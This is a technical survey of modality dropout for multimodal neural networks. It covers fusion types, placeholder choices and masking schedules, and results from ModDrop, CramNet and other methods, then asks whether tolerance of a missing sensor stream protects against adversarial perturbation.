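# Modality dropout: training networks to tolerate a missing input stream, and whether this protects against adversarial attack

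## Missing, noisy and attacked input streams

Modality dropout is a way of training neural networks that take in several kinds of data at once, such as the camera images and laser scans of a self-driving car, or the audio and video of a person talking. Each kind of input is called a modality, or stream. Modality dropout removes whole streams at random during training, so the network has to predict from whatever is left. ModDrop, a gesture recognition method, is a well-known early version.

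Modality dropout is usually used because sensors fail. *Deep Multimodal Learning with Missing Modality* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lists hardware faults, lost transmissions and privacy rules among the causes of missing data. One of its examples is NASA's Mars helicopter Ingenuity, whose tilt sensor failed in the planet's extreme temperature cycles, so NASA had to patch the navigation software. A network that copes without its camera will not necessarily cope with a camera image that somebody has deliberately altered, because an absent stream and an altered one are different problems.

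### Why systems combine streams

Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues (2019) published *nuScenes*, a set of driving recordings from Boston and Singapore made with six cameras, five radars and one lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. Cameras capture edges and color, which makes them good for identifying objects but poor for judging their distance. Lidar locates objects accurately in three dimensions, but its points are sparse, carry little information about appearance and typically reach only 50 to 150 meters. Radar reaches 200 to 300 meters and measures speed directly, but its returns are even sparser.

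The same work compared a lidar-only detector, PointPillars, with a camera-only one, MonoDIS. On average precision, a detection score out of 100, lidar scored higher for cars (68.4 against 47.8) and pedestrians (59.7 against 37.0). The camera scored higher for traffic cones (48.7 against 30.8) and bicycles (24.5 against 1.1), which are thin and return few laser points. Some of the camera's lead may be because MonoDIS was trained on rare classes more often. Detectors have improved a great deal since 2019, but *SARFusion* (2026) still gives much the same reasons for combining the two sensors: cameras are ambiguous about depth, and lidar data is sparser at a distance and worse in bad weather.

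Speech recognition depends more heavily on one stream, the sound. Some recognizers also use video of the speaker's lips, which background noise cannot corrupt. On a sentence-recognition task in *Beyond the Mouth* (2026), adding mouth features raised accuracy by only half a percentage point when the sound was clean, but by about eight points when noise was as strong as speech. Lips are still a poor substitute for sound, because many speech sounds look nearly identical on them. In *Dr. SHAP-AV*, Cappellazzo, Petridis and Pantic (2026) removed one stream at a time from six recognizers working on clean recordings. Removing the video changed little, while removing the sound multiplied the errors of most models by ten to a hundred.

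### Early, intermediate and late fusion

Fusion is the step at which a network combines its streams. It can come at three points:

```
Early:         camera + lidar -> one network -> answer

Intermediate:  camera -> features \
                                   joint layers -> answer
               lidar  -> features /

Late:          camera -> network -> answer A \


combined answer
               lidar  -> network -> answer B /
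```

The survey *All You Need for Object Detection* (2025) sorts camera-lidar systems by whether they combine raw data, intermediate features or final decisions. *MLF-4DRCNet* (2025) gives an example of each. PointPainting attaches image features to the laser points before the network processes them (early fusion), BEVFusion places features from both sensors on a shared bird's-eye map (intermediate fusion), and SparseFusion combines the outputs of separate detectors (late fusion).

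Late fusion is attractive if a sensor may fail. *DecoratingFusion* (2025) points out that each branch can still run alone, but that the combination is coarse and often performs poorly. Papers also use the fusion labels more loosely than the diagram suggests. In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) classify a model as late fusion when it joins features after two separate encoders, which is intermediate fusion in the diagram.

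### Redundant and complementary information

How much a surviving stream can do depends on what it shares with the lost one. Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying & Modeling Multimodal Interactions*, made this measurable with a tool from information theory. Let *I* be the number of bits that two streams, taken together, provide about the right answer *Y*. It splits into four parts:

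$$I(X_1, X_2; Y) = R + U_1 + U_2 + S$$

*R* is redundancy, the information that both streams carry. *U*₁ and *U*₂ are the information unique to each stream. *S* is synergy, the information available only when the two streams are read together. Suppose each stream is an independent random bit and the answer is whether the two bits differ. Then *S* is one bit and the other terms are zero, because neither stream alone carries any information about the answer. If both streams are copies of one coin flip and the answer is that flip, *R* is one bit and either stream alone is enough to determine the answer.

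If stream 1 is missing, only *R* + *U*₂ remains, and no training method can recover more than that. The unique part *U*₁ was found only in stream 1, and the synergy needed both streams, so only redundant information lets one stream stand in for another. In trained models, Liang and colleagues found that the loss from removing a stream correlated at 0.8 with its unique information. Where a stream had almost no unique information, the loss correlated with synergy instead (0.73) and had practically no correlation with redundancy (0.01). *Information-Theoretic Decomposition for Multimodal Interaction Learning* (2026) still uses the same four quantities.

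Real tasks differ a good deal in how much their input streams overlap. *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2022) used a color image and two depth maps, one from lidar and one from stereo cameras, from the driving dataset KITTI. These streams are highly redundant. A detector built without the color image scored 90.4 on cars, against 93.5 with all three streams. The paper also used EPIC-Kitchens, a set of first-person cooking videos whose pictures, motion and sound overlap less. A model built without the pictures identified 21.9 percent of actions correctly, against 30.2 percent with all three streams.

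Even when input streams carry redundant information, a network may not use it. *On Single Source Robustness in Deep Fusion Models* (Kim and Ghosh, 2019) shows why with a linear model. Suppose the answer depends, with weight β, on a quantity that both streams carry. The model can read that quantity from stream 1 with weight *g*₁ and from stream 2 with weight *g*₂, and any split with *g*₁ + *g*₂ = β predicts clean data perfectly. A model that relies almost entirely on stream 2 therefore does as well on clean data as a balanced one, but it does worse when stream 2 is corrupted. This lopsided reliance is called stream preference.

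### Three test conditions

A model *f* takes streams *x*₁ to *x*ₖ, and *x*₋ᵢ denotes all of them except stream *i*. The loss *L* grows as the model's output moves away from the correct answer *y*. Whether stream *i* is missing, noisy or attacked, the other streams stay clean.

In a missing-stream test, the tester swaps the whole stream for a fixed placeholder *p*, such as zeros:

$$L(f(p,\, x_{-i}),\, y)$$

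In *Do More Modalities Always Help?*, Sui, Tan and colleagues (2026) ran this test on models that classify pairs of text and image, trained only on complete pairs, across 27 combinations of architecture and dataset. Removing the image lowered F1, a score that balances false alarms against misses, by an average of 4.74 points, with a range of 0.08 to 20.29. In 26 of the 27 cases, a model trained only on text beat the text-and-image model with its image removed. Because both models had the same information, this gap comes from how the text-and-image model learned to combine its streams, and it is the part of the loss that modality dropout might repair.

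In the noisy condition the stream is still there, with a random disturbance η added. The quantity of interest is the average loss over many draws:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\eta}\left[L(f(x_i + \eta,\, x_{-i}),\, y)\right]$$

*MissMAC-Bench* (2026), an emotion recognition benchmark, treats the loss of a whole input stream as harder to handle than noise or gaps within one. That ranking is reasonable for accidental damage but does not carry over to adversarial attacks.

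The third condition is a single-stream attack. An adversary may add any change δ to stream *i*, provided that its size stays within a perturbation budget ε, and picks the change that does most harm:

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(f(x_i + \delta,\, x_{-i}),\, y)$$

Yang and colleagues use this definition, and they report that attacking one stream can make standard fusion fail. The bars around δ denote a norm, which measures size; a common choice is the largest change to any single pixel. For the images in EPIC-Kitchens they set ε at 8/256, so no pixel could change by more than about 3 percent of its range. Words can't be changed by small amounts as pixels can, so for text they let the attacker replace one word per sentence.

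Random noise can have a much smaller effect on average than the worst-case attack of the same size. In a model that adds up 10,000 pixel values with equal weights, random changes of +ε or −ε mostly cancel, typically moving the sum by about 100ε. An attacker who pushes every pixel by ε in the same direction moves it by 10,000ε. The loss under the worst-case attack is never lower than the loss under noise that stays within the attacker's budget.

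No such inequality connects the loss under attack to the loss with a missing stream. Turning a mid-gray pixel black changes it by half its range, so an attacker limited to 3 percent can't blank the image. A model could therefore do well on one test and badly on the other.

Researchers also sometimes use "adversarial" for disturbances chosen without searching for the worst case. Zhou and colleagues apply it to blurs, lens distortions and radar corruptions of preset strength, so their tests are closer to the noisy condition. Moderate camera disturbances still severely degraded the five camera-radar systems they examined, while radar disturbances did less damage.

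### Finding the worst change: PGD

Nobody can check every permitted δ, so attackers search. The standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the reference attack. With a limit on the change to each pixel, it works as follows:

1. Start from a random point within the budget around the clean input.
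2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which gives for each pixel the direction that would increase the error.
3. Move every pixel a small step α in that direction.
4. If a pixel has strayed beyond ε from its original value, clip it back. This is the "projection".
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, often ten times or more.

In symbols, with Π for the clipping and *t* for the step:

$$x_i^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x_i^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_{x_i} L(f(x_i^{t},\, x_{-i}),\, y)\right)$$

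PGD computes the gradient through the whole network, including fusion, so the attack accounts for what the clean streams contribute. Mądry and colleagues restarted the search from 100,000 random points for each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They took this as evidence that other gradient-based attacks would rarely do much better. This isn't proof, because the change PGD finds may not be the most harmful one. Failure under PGD therefore proves that a model is vulnerable, but a model that withstands it may still fail under a stronger search.

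### How the experiments keep score

Classifiers have the simplest measure, accuracy, which is the share of examples they get right.

An object detector proposes boxes, each with a confidence score. Precision is the share of proposed boxes that match a real object, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. Accepting less confident boxes raises recall but usually lowers precision. Average precision (AP) is the area under the curve of precision against recall. The nuScenes benchmark counts a match when the centers of the proposed and real boxes lie within a set distance on the ground. It ignores the parts of the curve where precision or recall is below 10 percent, then averages AP over four distances (0.5, 1, 2 and 4 meters) and ten object classes to give mean average precision (mAP). KITTI instead matches boxes by how much they overlap, so scores from the two benchmarks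 are not comparable.

The nuScenes detection score (NDS) also rewards accurate boxes:

$$\mathrm{NDS} = \tfrac{1}{10}\left[5\,\mathrm{mAP} + \sum_{j=1}^{5}\left(1 - \min(1, e_j)\right)\right]$$

The five errors *e* cover position, size, orientation, velocity and attributes such as sitting or standing. mAP gets half the weight, as it still does in *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026). In the 2019 comparison, PointPillars and MonoDIS had almost identical mAP (30.5 and 30.4), but PointPillars had a higher NDS (45.3 to 38.4) because lidar gave it better positions and speeds.

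Retention, the share of full-input performance that remains when a stream is missing, depends on the score used. If losing a sensor halved the mAP of PointPillars but left the five errors unchanged, retention would be 50 percent by mAP and 83 percent by NDS.

The usual measure for speech is word error rate (WER), which is the number of words the system substitutes, drops or inserts, divided by the number of words spoken. *AVSRBench* (Jain and Harte, 2026) gives an example in which a recognizer transcribed "place blue in b 7 please" as "place blew and be 7 please". Three of the six words are wrong, so the WER is 50 percent. Character error rate (CER) counts errors by character instead, and here it is only 21 percent (5 edits over 24 characters, including spaces) because "blew" is nearly "blue". Lower is better for both. Inserted words can push WER past 100 percent, and one model that Jain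 and Harte tested reached 116 percent from lip video alone.

### Does tolerance of absence predict tolerance of attack?

If a model scores well when a placeholder replaces one stream, will it also score well when an attacker alters that stream within a budget ε?

There is a decent argument that modality dropout should protect against adversarial attack. Yang, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying and Enhancing Multi-modal Robustness with Modality Preference*, treat missing and attacked streams as separate threats to the same models. They trace part of the weakness to models relying heavily on one stream, which makes attacks on that stream more effective. On a dataset of short videos with sound, attacks on the audio did more damage than attacks on the picture, both with ordinary training and with three methods meant to make models robust. The same reliance ought to hurt when the preferred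 stream is missing, so training that spreads reliance across streams might help in both cases.

Modality dropout may not protect against adversarial attack, because it trains the network on blank streams but not on streams that look plausible and are wrong. The placeholder for a missing stream is the same every time, so the network can learn to recognize it and fall back on the other streams. An attacked image looks almost exactly like a clean one, so the network has no cue to stop using it.

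## How whole streams are dropped during training

Modality dropout adds one step to ordinary training: before an example goes into the network, a random draw decides which of its streams to blank. For an example with streams *x*₁ to *x*ₖ and correct answer *y*, the procedure is:

1. Draw a mask with one number per stream, where *m*ᵢ = 1 means that stream *i* goes and *m*ᵢ = 0 means that it stays.
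2. Wherever *m*ᵢ = 1, put the placeholder *p*ᵢ in place of *x*ᵢ.
3. Run the network on the result and compute the ordinary loss against *y*, which stays the same whatever the mask.
4. Update the weights, then draw a new mask for the next example.

At test time there is no drawing. The placeholder goes in only where a stream is really missing.

Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Knockout*, wrote out what this procedure minimizes. Averaged over many draws, the loss is a weighted sum with one term for each possible mask:

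$$\sum_{m} P(m)\;\mathbb{E}\left[L(f(x'(m)),\, y)\right]$$

where *x*′(*m*) is the example after blanking. A single network therefore trains on as many tasks as there are masks, and the probabilities *P*(*m*) set how much each task counts.

Their analysis requires that the mask not depend on the example's content or its answer. If lidar went missing only in rainy training scenes, for example, the placeholder would become a sign of rain. The placeholder must also be a value that real data never takes, so that the network can tell a blank stream from a real one. If both conditions hold, and the network is large and has plenty of data, its prediction with a placeholder approaches the best possible prediction from the remaining streams.

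### ModDrop and the ChaLearn gestures

In *ModDrop*, Neverova, Wolf and colleagues (2015) trained a network to find and name 20 kinds of Italian conversational gesture among other movements. They used 13,858 gestures from the ChaLearn 2014 competition, recorded with a depth camera. The network had four paths. Two took video, one of each hand, combining grayscale and depth images. A third took upper-body pose, as 183 measurements per frame computed from 11 joints. The fourth took sound, which the team added from an earlier edition of the competition in which people spoke a matching phrase with each gesture.

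Each path was first trained alone as a gesture classifier, because the streams differ so much in size and noise that a network trained on all of them at once is likely to overfit some and underfit others.

Then they joined the paths through a shared layer, and did so gradually. Each unit in that layer initially belongs to one stream *k*, and its output is

$$h^{(k)} = \sigma\left(W^{(k,k)}x^{(k)} + \gamma \sum_{m \neq k} W^{(m,k)}x^{(m)} + b^{(k)}\right)$$

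where σ is the unit's activation function. With γ = 0, nothing crosses from one stream to another, and the starting weights make the whole network average the four separate predictions. Setting γ = 1 lets it learn connections between streams.

The team began dropping whole streams at this last stage. They set each stream to zero independently with a probability of 10 percent, a rate they chose on validation data. They also used ordinary dropout, which zeroes individual input values instead of whole streams, at 20 percent. The table shows the share of short video segments that the network classified correctly with and without ModDrop.

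| Test condition | Ordinary dropout only (%) | With ModDrop (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All streams intact | 96.77 | 96.81 |
| Left hand missing | 89.09 | 91.87 |
| Right hand missing | 81.25 | 85.36 |
| Both hands missing | 53.13 | 73.28 |
| Body pose missing | 38.41 | 92.82 |
| Sound missing | 84.10 | 92.59 |
| Left hand noisy | 95.36 | 95.75 |
| Right hand noisy | 95.48 | 95.92 |
| Both hands noisy | 94.55 | 95.06 |
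| Body pose noisy | 93.31 | 94.28 |
| Sound noisy | 94.76 | 94.96 |

ModDrop helped most when the body pose was missing, raising the share of its accuracy that the network kept from 40 to 96 percent. The other three streams evidently held most of the needed information, but without ModDrop the network had not learned to use them without the pose. Losing both hands still lowered accuracy considerably, perhaps because finger shapes appear in no other stream, or because dropping each hand independently 10 percent of the time removes both in only 1 percent of training examples.

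The noise was "pepper" noise at 50 percent, which blanks values at random within a stream. ModDrop gained less than a point in every noisy condition, because the network trained without it already tolerated the noise. This was probably due to ordinary dropout, which also blanks scattered values.

ModDrop also did little to improve accuracy when the inputs were intact. Accuracy was 91.94 percent without separate training or dropout. Separate training raised it to 94.96, adding ordinary dropout raised it to 96.31, and adding the averaging initialization raised it to 96.77. ModDrop added another 0.04 points, bringing it to 96.81. The team had already won the competition, against 16 others, with a version that did not use ModDrop.

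The ModDrop paper also includes a simpler test on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with each image cut into quarters that serve as four streams. With one quarter covered, ModDrop reduced errors from 10.74 to 2.30 percent. It can also help with combinations that are rare in training. With three quarters covered, it reduced errors from 68.03 to 24.88 percent, although at a 10 percent drop rate only about 1 training example in 280 has three quarters missing.

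The method has changed little since. *Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities* (2026) describes zeroing whole streams as the simplest strategy of its kind and notes that the benefit varies substantially between architectures and datasets.

### Modout drops connections instead

*Modout* (Li, Neverova and colleagues, 2017) randomly drops connections between streams instead of the streams themselves. It divides the units of each hidden layer into groups, one per stream. At each training step, a random draw for every ordered pair of groups determines whether signals can pass from the first group to the second. Four streams therefore require 12 draws per layer. The network learns the probabilities, which start at 0.5, together with its weights, so training can determine which streams to mix and at which layer.

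The procedure never drops connections within a stream's own group, so every stream reaches the network at every training step and the network is not prepared for a blank stream.

On the ChaLearn gestures, with a plainer network than the original, Modout combined with ordinary dropout reached 93.8 percent accuracy, compared with 92.4 percent for ModDrop with ordinary dropout and 92.5 percent for ordinary dropout alone. Li and colleagues tested only with all the streams present. Modout looks like the better way to learn how to combine streams, but there is no evidence that it helps when one is missing.

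### Blanking the input or the features

Blanking the raw input is the easiest method to program, because it takes a few lines of code and works with an existing image network. In *Input Dropout for Spatially Aligned Modalities* (2020), de Blois, Garon and colleagues stacked a depth or thermal image onto a color image as extra channels and zeroed channels at random. They wanted to train with depth but deploy with only a color camera. On indoor object crops, accuracy from color alone rose from 47.5 to 49.5 percent, compared with 58.9 percent for a network that had real depth at test time. ModDrop scored 44.3 percent in the same comparison.

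When a stream's input is set to zero, its encoder, which turns raw data into features, can still produce nonzero features because of its constant terms. Blanking the features after the encoder avoids this and can also save computation. Gu, Saito and Ma (2025), in *Learning Contrastive Multimodal Fusion with Improved Modality Dropout*, kept their encoders for chest scans and patient records frozen and blanked features just before fusion, so they did not have to rerun the encoders for each mask.

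In *CramNet*, Hwang, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2022) compared dropping a sensor at several stages of their detector, which converts camera and radar data into 3D points with features attached, then merges the two sets. Without sensor dropout, its average precision was 56.2. Blanking a sensor's raw input during training lowered this to 55.8, while removing its points raised it to 58.6, and blanking the features but keeping the points in place raised it to 61.2. Hwang and colleagues suggest that the last option works best because the early layers continue to train on real data.

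These scores come from tests with both sensors working, though. A network that receives a sensor's points without their features still receives the locations of that sensor's detections, which a dead sensor would not provide. The comparison is therefore good evidence about regularization but weaker evidence about which method best prepares a network for a lost sensor.

### How much to remove at once

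Methods differ in how much data each mask covers. ModDrop masked blocks of five frames. Speech systems drop video for single frames or for whole utterances. *Handling and Interpreting Missing Modalities in Patient Clinical Trajectories* (2026) drops a stream from a patient's entire record with a probability of 15 percent.

A sensible rule is to imitate during training the failures expected in use, and Nguyen and colleagues have some evidence for it. They identified trees from street-level and aerial photographs, and during training blanked either all of a photograph's features or individual features at random. With only the street photograph available at test time in Columbus, the F1 score was 0.417 with whole-photograph blanking, 0.381 with feature-by-feature blanking, and 0.357 with no blanking. With only the aerial photograph, the scores were 0.309, 0.284 and 0.313, so whole-photograph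 blanking again beat feature-by-feature blanking but did no better than no blanking.

Some applications need masks of more than one size. *Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities* describes work on Alzheimer's disease in which patients may lack one type of scan at a visit or miss the entire visit.

### Masking schedules

Suppose a network drops each of its two streams independently with probability 0.25. Both are kept with probability 0.75 × 0.75 = 56.25 percent, exactly one is kept with probability 2 × 0.25 × 0.75 = 37.5 percent, and neither is kept with probability 0.25 × 0.25 = 6.25 percent. A schedule that never drops both at once could instead present both streams half of the time and each one alone a quarter of the time.

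| Streams present | Independent, rate 0.25 | Mutually exclusive |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 56.25% | 50% |
| Stream 1 only | 18.75% | 25% |
| Stream 2 only | 18.75% | 25% |
| Neither | 6.25% | 0% |

Each stream is absent from a quarter of the examples under both schedules, so a paper that reports only "a dropout rate of 0.25" doesn't tell readers which schedule it used. The exclusive schedule produces a third more single-stream examples and no empty ones, from which a network can learn only how common each answer is. Some programs redraw the mask whenever it removes both streams. With independent draws at 0.25, redrawing leaves 60 percent of examples with both streams and 20 percent with each stream alone, which lowers the actual dropout rate to 0.20.

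CramNet drops sensors less often and never drops both at once. With probability 0.2, it removes either the camera or the radar, each equally likely. The detector therefore trains on both sensors 80 percent of the time and on each alone 10 percent of the time.

De Blois and colleagues used two schedules, depending on the task. For tracking objects and detecting pedestrians, they gave the network color alone, the extra stream alone or both, with equal probability. For removing haze from photographs, they dropped the extra stream half of the time but always kept the color image, because without it the network would have had to produce a photograph from a depth map.

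Independent draws make more sense when there are many streams and several may fail together, since they eventually cover every combination. However, they make intact examples rare. With *k* streams, each dropped at rate *r*, the intact share is (1 − *r*)ᵏ. At a rate of 0.25, only 32 percent of examples stay intact with four streams. Nguyen and colleagues set their rates so that about half of the training batches stay intact. Solving (1 − *r*)ᵏ = 0.5 gives a rate of 0.29 for two streams, 0.21 for three and 0.16 for four.

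With few streams, a network can be trained on every combination of them at each step instead of on a random sample. Gu and colleagues computed the loss for the scan and the record together, for the scan alone and for the record alone, and added the three. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen sick patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. For predicting lung cancer within a year from the scan alone, AUROC was 0.707 with random drops and 0.738 with all combinations at every step. In most of their other comparisons the difference was under 0.01. With few streams the method takes little extra computation and may help, but the number of combinations roughly doubles with each added stream.

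### What to put in the gap

Sui and colleagues list a mask token, zeros and a learned vector as practical ways to represent an absent stream. Other work has used averages, extreme values and random noise. The main consideration is whether the network can distinguish the placeholder from real data.

If a single measurement is truly zero in 10 percent of cases and training replaces it with zero at a rate of 0.25, then 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.10) = 77 percent of the zeros that reach the network are placeholders and 23 percent are real. The network can't distinguish them, so its answer to a zero is a blend of the right answers for a missing measurement and a measurement of zero, and is wrong for both.

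Nguyen and colleagues compared placeholders for a missing input in a simulation with two numerical inputs and two classes. With one input missing, a network trained with the average as its placeholder had an error rate of 35.5 percent. With an out-of-range placeholder, the rate was 25.6 percent, close to the 25.3 percent of a model built for the remaining input alone. Using the average also raised the error rate when nothing was missing, from 0.07 to 2.1 percent. They recommend a placeholder of −1 for numbers scaled to between 0 and 1, a value such as 10 for unbounded numbers scaled to unit variance, and an extra category for categorical data.

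Images need different treatment. When the same group segmented brain tumors from four types of MRI scan, replacing a dropped scan with the average image worked better than using an all-zero image, which generally worked better than an image filled with −1. They attribute this to out-of-range images making the gradients unstable. An average image is also less likely to be mistaken for real data than an average number is. If 1,000 features vary independently with mean zero and unit variance, a typical example lies about √1000 ≈ 32 units from the origin and practically none lies near it. A vector of zeros is therefore unmistakable, even though zero is an ordinary value for each feature.

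Extreme values do work as placeholders for missing inputs in some systems. *Modality Dropout for Multimodal Device Directed Speech Detection* (Krishna, Dharur and colleagues, 2023) describes a detector built at Apple that detects whether a person is speaking to a voice assistant. In the tests, −1 replaced a missing score and −99999 filled a missing feature vector. The researchers set the detector to reject 10 percent of genuine requests and measured the share of other speech it accepted. Modality dropout reduced this share from 11.5 to 10.6 percent with 30 percent of the inputs missing, and from 6.5 to 5.7 percent with complete inputs.

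A learned placeholder starts as an arbitrary vector and changes during training along with the weights. When Gu and colleagues predicted cancer within a year from the scan alone, replacing zeros with learned vectors raised AUROC from 0.707 to 0.741 with streams dropped at random, and from 0.738 to 0.751 with training on all combinations of streams. Some networks can't use zeros. The network in *Handling and Interpreting Missing Modalities in Patient Clinical Trajectories* rescales every feature vector to length one, which is impossible for a vector of zeros, so it learns a separate placeholder for each stream.

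A dropped stream can be replaced with random noise, which is different every time. In *Self-attention fusion for audiovisual emotion recognition with incomplete data*, Chumachenko, Iosifidis and Gabbouj (2022) replaced either the face video or the voice with random numbers. They also tried a "soft" version of dropout, which multiplies one stream by a random number α between 0 and 1 and the other by 1 − α. Neither stream disappears completely, but the network can't rely on either being strong.

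The training data mixed intact, zeroed and softly attenuated examples, so the effect of soft attenuation alone is unknown. For one of the fusion designs, training on this mixture raised accuracy from 18.6 to 58.1 percent on voice alone, from 22.8 to 72.8 percent on video alone, and from 76.0 to 81.6 percent on both. When noise replaced the missing stream in both training and testing, the same design scored 58.3 percent on voice alone, 71.7 percent on video alone, and 78.3 percent on both.

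Medical data can call for two placeholders per stream, one for measurements missing from the data and one for those dropped during training. A doctor may have skipped a scan because the patient seemed healthy, so a missing scan carries information that a dropped one does not. Nguyen and colleagues therefore recommend two different values. In their Alzheimer's forecasts, they used −10 for missing measurements and 10 for dropped ones.

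### Rates that change during training

Most methods fix the dropout rates before training. Krishna and colleagues, for example, tuned a separate rate for each stream on validation data. *ShapKO* (Nizam, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead adjusts the rates during training. It drops the network's most useful streams most often, which is meant to counter stream preference.

Every few epochs (passes through the training data) they test the current network on every combination of streams. From the scores *v* they compute each stream's Shapley value, a measure from game theory of what a player adds to a team, averaged over the orders in which players could join. For two streams it is

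$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[v(1) - v(\varnothing)\right] + \tfrac{1}{2}\left[v(1,2) - v(2)\right]$$

Suppose a network scores 75 with sound and video, 70 with sound alone, 40 with video alone and 10 with neither. Sound is then worth ½ × 60 + ½ × 35 = 47.5 and video ½ × 30 + ½ × 5 = 17.5. ShapKO subtracts the smallest value from all of them and rescales the results into weights *w* that sum to one. The new dropout rate is

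$$r_m = \mathrm{clip}\left(r\,(w_m/\bar{w})^{\delta},\; r_{\min},\; r_{\max}\right)$$

where *r* is the rate that leaves half of the examples intact, *w̄* is the average weight and δ sets how strongly the rates react. With δ = 0.5, the rate for sound rises from 0.29 to 0.41 unless the upper limit stops it, and the rate for video drops to the lower limit.

Because of the subtraction, the weakest stream always gets a weight of zero. If there are only two streams, the stronger one always gets a weight of one, however small its lead. Nizam and colleagues tested the method on three and four streams, where the weights can vary more.

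ShapKO detected prostate cancer from three types of MRI scan with an AUROC of 0.887 when all three were available, compared with 0.840 for fixed dropout rates and 0.831 for ordinary training. It beat fixed rates on six of the seven combinations of scans, but scored lower on the scan type that was least informative alone (0.663 against 0.685). Scores varied across the five test folds about as much as they did between methods, or more, and the gains in a survival prediction task were modest. Adaptive rates are promising but have not yet shown a clear advantage over well-chosen fixed ones.

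### Keeping performance on complete inputs

Training on blanked streams can cost accuracy when everything is present. Hao, Zhong and Tang (2024), in *CoLA*, addressed this in networks that mark the most eye-catching object in a pair of color and thermal images. Their "conditional dropout" starts from a network already trained on complete pairs. It freezes the encoders, makes a trainable copy of them, and adds the copy's output through a layer *Z* whose weights begin at zero:

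$$g = F(x';\,\theta_{\text{frozen}}) + Z\left(F(x';\,\theta_{\text{copy}})\right)$$

The copied encoders contribute nothing at first, so the network behaves as it did before. As training with blanked streams continues, they learn to compensate for the missing input, while the frozen original encoders keep what they learned from complete pairs. This method requires storing and running a second set of encoders.

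| Training | Complete pair | Color missing | Thermal missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.834 | 0.754 | 0.789 |
| Plain modality dropout | 0.805 | 0.759 | 0.795 |
| Conditional dropout | 0.843 | 0.774 | 0.822 |

The scores are F-measures, the family that includes F1. Plain modality dropout lowered the score on complete pairs by 0.029 and brought very small gains elsewhere, but most of the loss came from training for longer. The dropout was applied during 60 additional epochs, and Hao and colleagues report that 60 additional epochs without any dropping also lowered the score, to 0.810. The study explicitly excludes adversarial noise, so it is unknown whether the copied encoders would help against an attack.

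### Common faults

The easiest mistake is to use one placeholder in training and another in deployment. Suppose the training program subtracts the mean pixel value of 0.5, divides by the standard deviation of 0.25, and then blanks a camera by writing zeros, which correspond to a uniform mid-gray image. If the real camera fails by sending black frames, the network receives −2 everywhere. It has learned to ignore a gray image, but it may treat a black one as a view of a very dark street.

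In Nguyen and colleagues' simulation, a network trained without a placeholder had an error rate of 39.7 percent when one input was missing, compared with 25.6 percent for a network trained with a suitable one. Using a different placeholder in testing than in training could lose much of that improvement, and papers do not always give enough detail to rule out such a mismatch. Krishna and colleagues specify −99999 for their test data but describe training only as dropout on the input layers, which usually means zeros.

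A standard dropout layer with dropout rate *r* multiplies the values it keeps by 1/(1 − *r*) to keep the average signal constant. This is a problem when the layer drops whole streams, because at a rate of 0.25 every surviving stream is a third stronger in training than in use.

CramNet states in its text that the camera and radar are never dropped together, but its equation omits the term that would keep one sensor when the other is dropped. Code that followed the equation exactly would blank both sensors in 20 percent of examples and never train the network on one alone.

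Modality dropout does not help some architectures cope with a missing stream. One of the fusion designs that Chumachenko and colleagues tested scored 13.3 percent on video alone, about what guessing among seven emotions would give, whether or not it was trained with modality dropout. Its final features probably all came from the audio, so training with the audio blanked could not improve its predictions from video.

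## What theory predicts about missing and attacked streams

Tolerance of a missing stream and tolerance of an attacked one don't imply each other, because an attacker limited to small changes usually can't turn a stream into the placeholder used when it is missing. Suppose the correct answer is either "plus" or "minus", which stream 1 encodes as +1 or −1 and stream 2 as +0.01 or −0.01. Classifier A uses only the sign of stream 1. No change smaller than 1 can reverse its answer, but it can only guess when a zero replaces stream 1. Classifier B uses the sign of stream 2, or the sign of stream 1 if stream 2 is exactly zero. It makes no mistakes when either stream is missing, but a change of 0.02 to stream 2 can reverse its answer.

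### An attacker without a budget

If the attacker may replace a stream with anything at all, the placeholder is one of the options:

$$\max_{x'} L(f(x',\, x_{-i}),\, y) \;\ge\; L(f(p,\, x_{-i}),\, y)$$

A model that withstands every replacement therefore also copes with a missing stream. The reverse is false, as classifier B shows.

To withstand every replacement of stream 1, a model must give the same answer whatever stream 1 contains, so it can't be using stream 1 for that example. With two streams, no classifier can do this for both. For instance, combining the picture from a recording of a dog with the sound from a recording of a cat gives an input that is both the cat recording with its picture replaced and the dog recording with its sound replaced. A classifier that withstood both replacements would have to answer "cat" and "dog" at once.

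With three redundant streams, a majority vote can correct for one false stream. Two are enough if one stream is missing, because the network can detect which one is blank. The same counts apply to copies of a bit in coding theory, where a missing stream corresponds to an erasure (a lost bit at a known position) and a false stream to an error (a flipped bit at an unknown position).

### The unavoidable cost of a missing stream

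Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *What Makes for Robust Multi-modal Models in the Face of Missing Modalities?*, put limits on the part of the loss that no training method can recover. Let *Z* be the lost stream, *X* the remaining one and *Y* the answer, which is one of *K* classes. The information about *Y* that *Z* adds once *X* is known is Γ = *I*(*Z*; *Y* | *X*), which equals *Z*'s unique information plus the synergy. If *H* is the uncertainty about *Y* that remains even with both streams, the lowest possible error rate without *Z* satisfies

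$$\frac{H + \Gamma - \ln 2}{\ln K} \;\le\; P_{\text{miss}} \;\le\; 1 - e^{-(H+\Gamma)}$$

Suppose there are ten classes, the two streams together determine the answer (*H* = 0), and *Z* adds 1.5 nats, or about 2.2 bits. Without *Z*, the best possible error rate is between 35 and 78 percent. This range is wide, but even its lower limit rules out good performance. If *Z* adds nothing (Γ = 0), the limits are the same as with both streams present.

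Li and colleagues assume that nobody tells the model which stream is missing and that it still receives some input there, such as constant noise from a broken sensor. This input carries no information, but it isn't chosen to mislead, so an attacked stream can do more harm. On a question with two equally likely answers, a model that loses its only useful stream is still right half the time by guessing, but an attacker who controls that stream may be able to make the model wrong every time.

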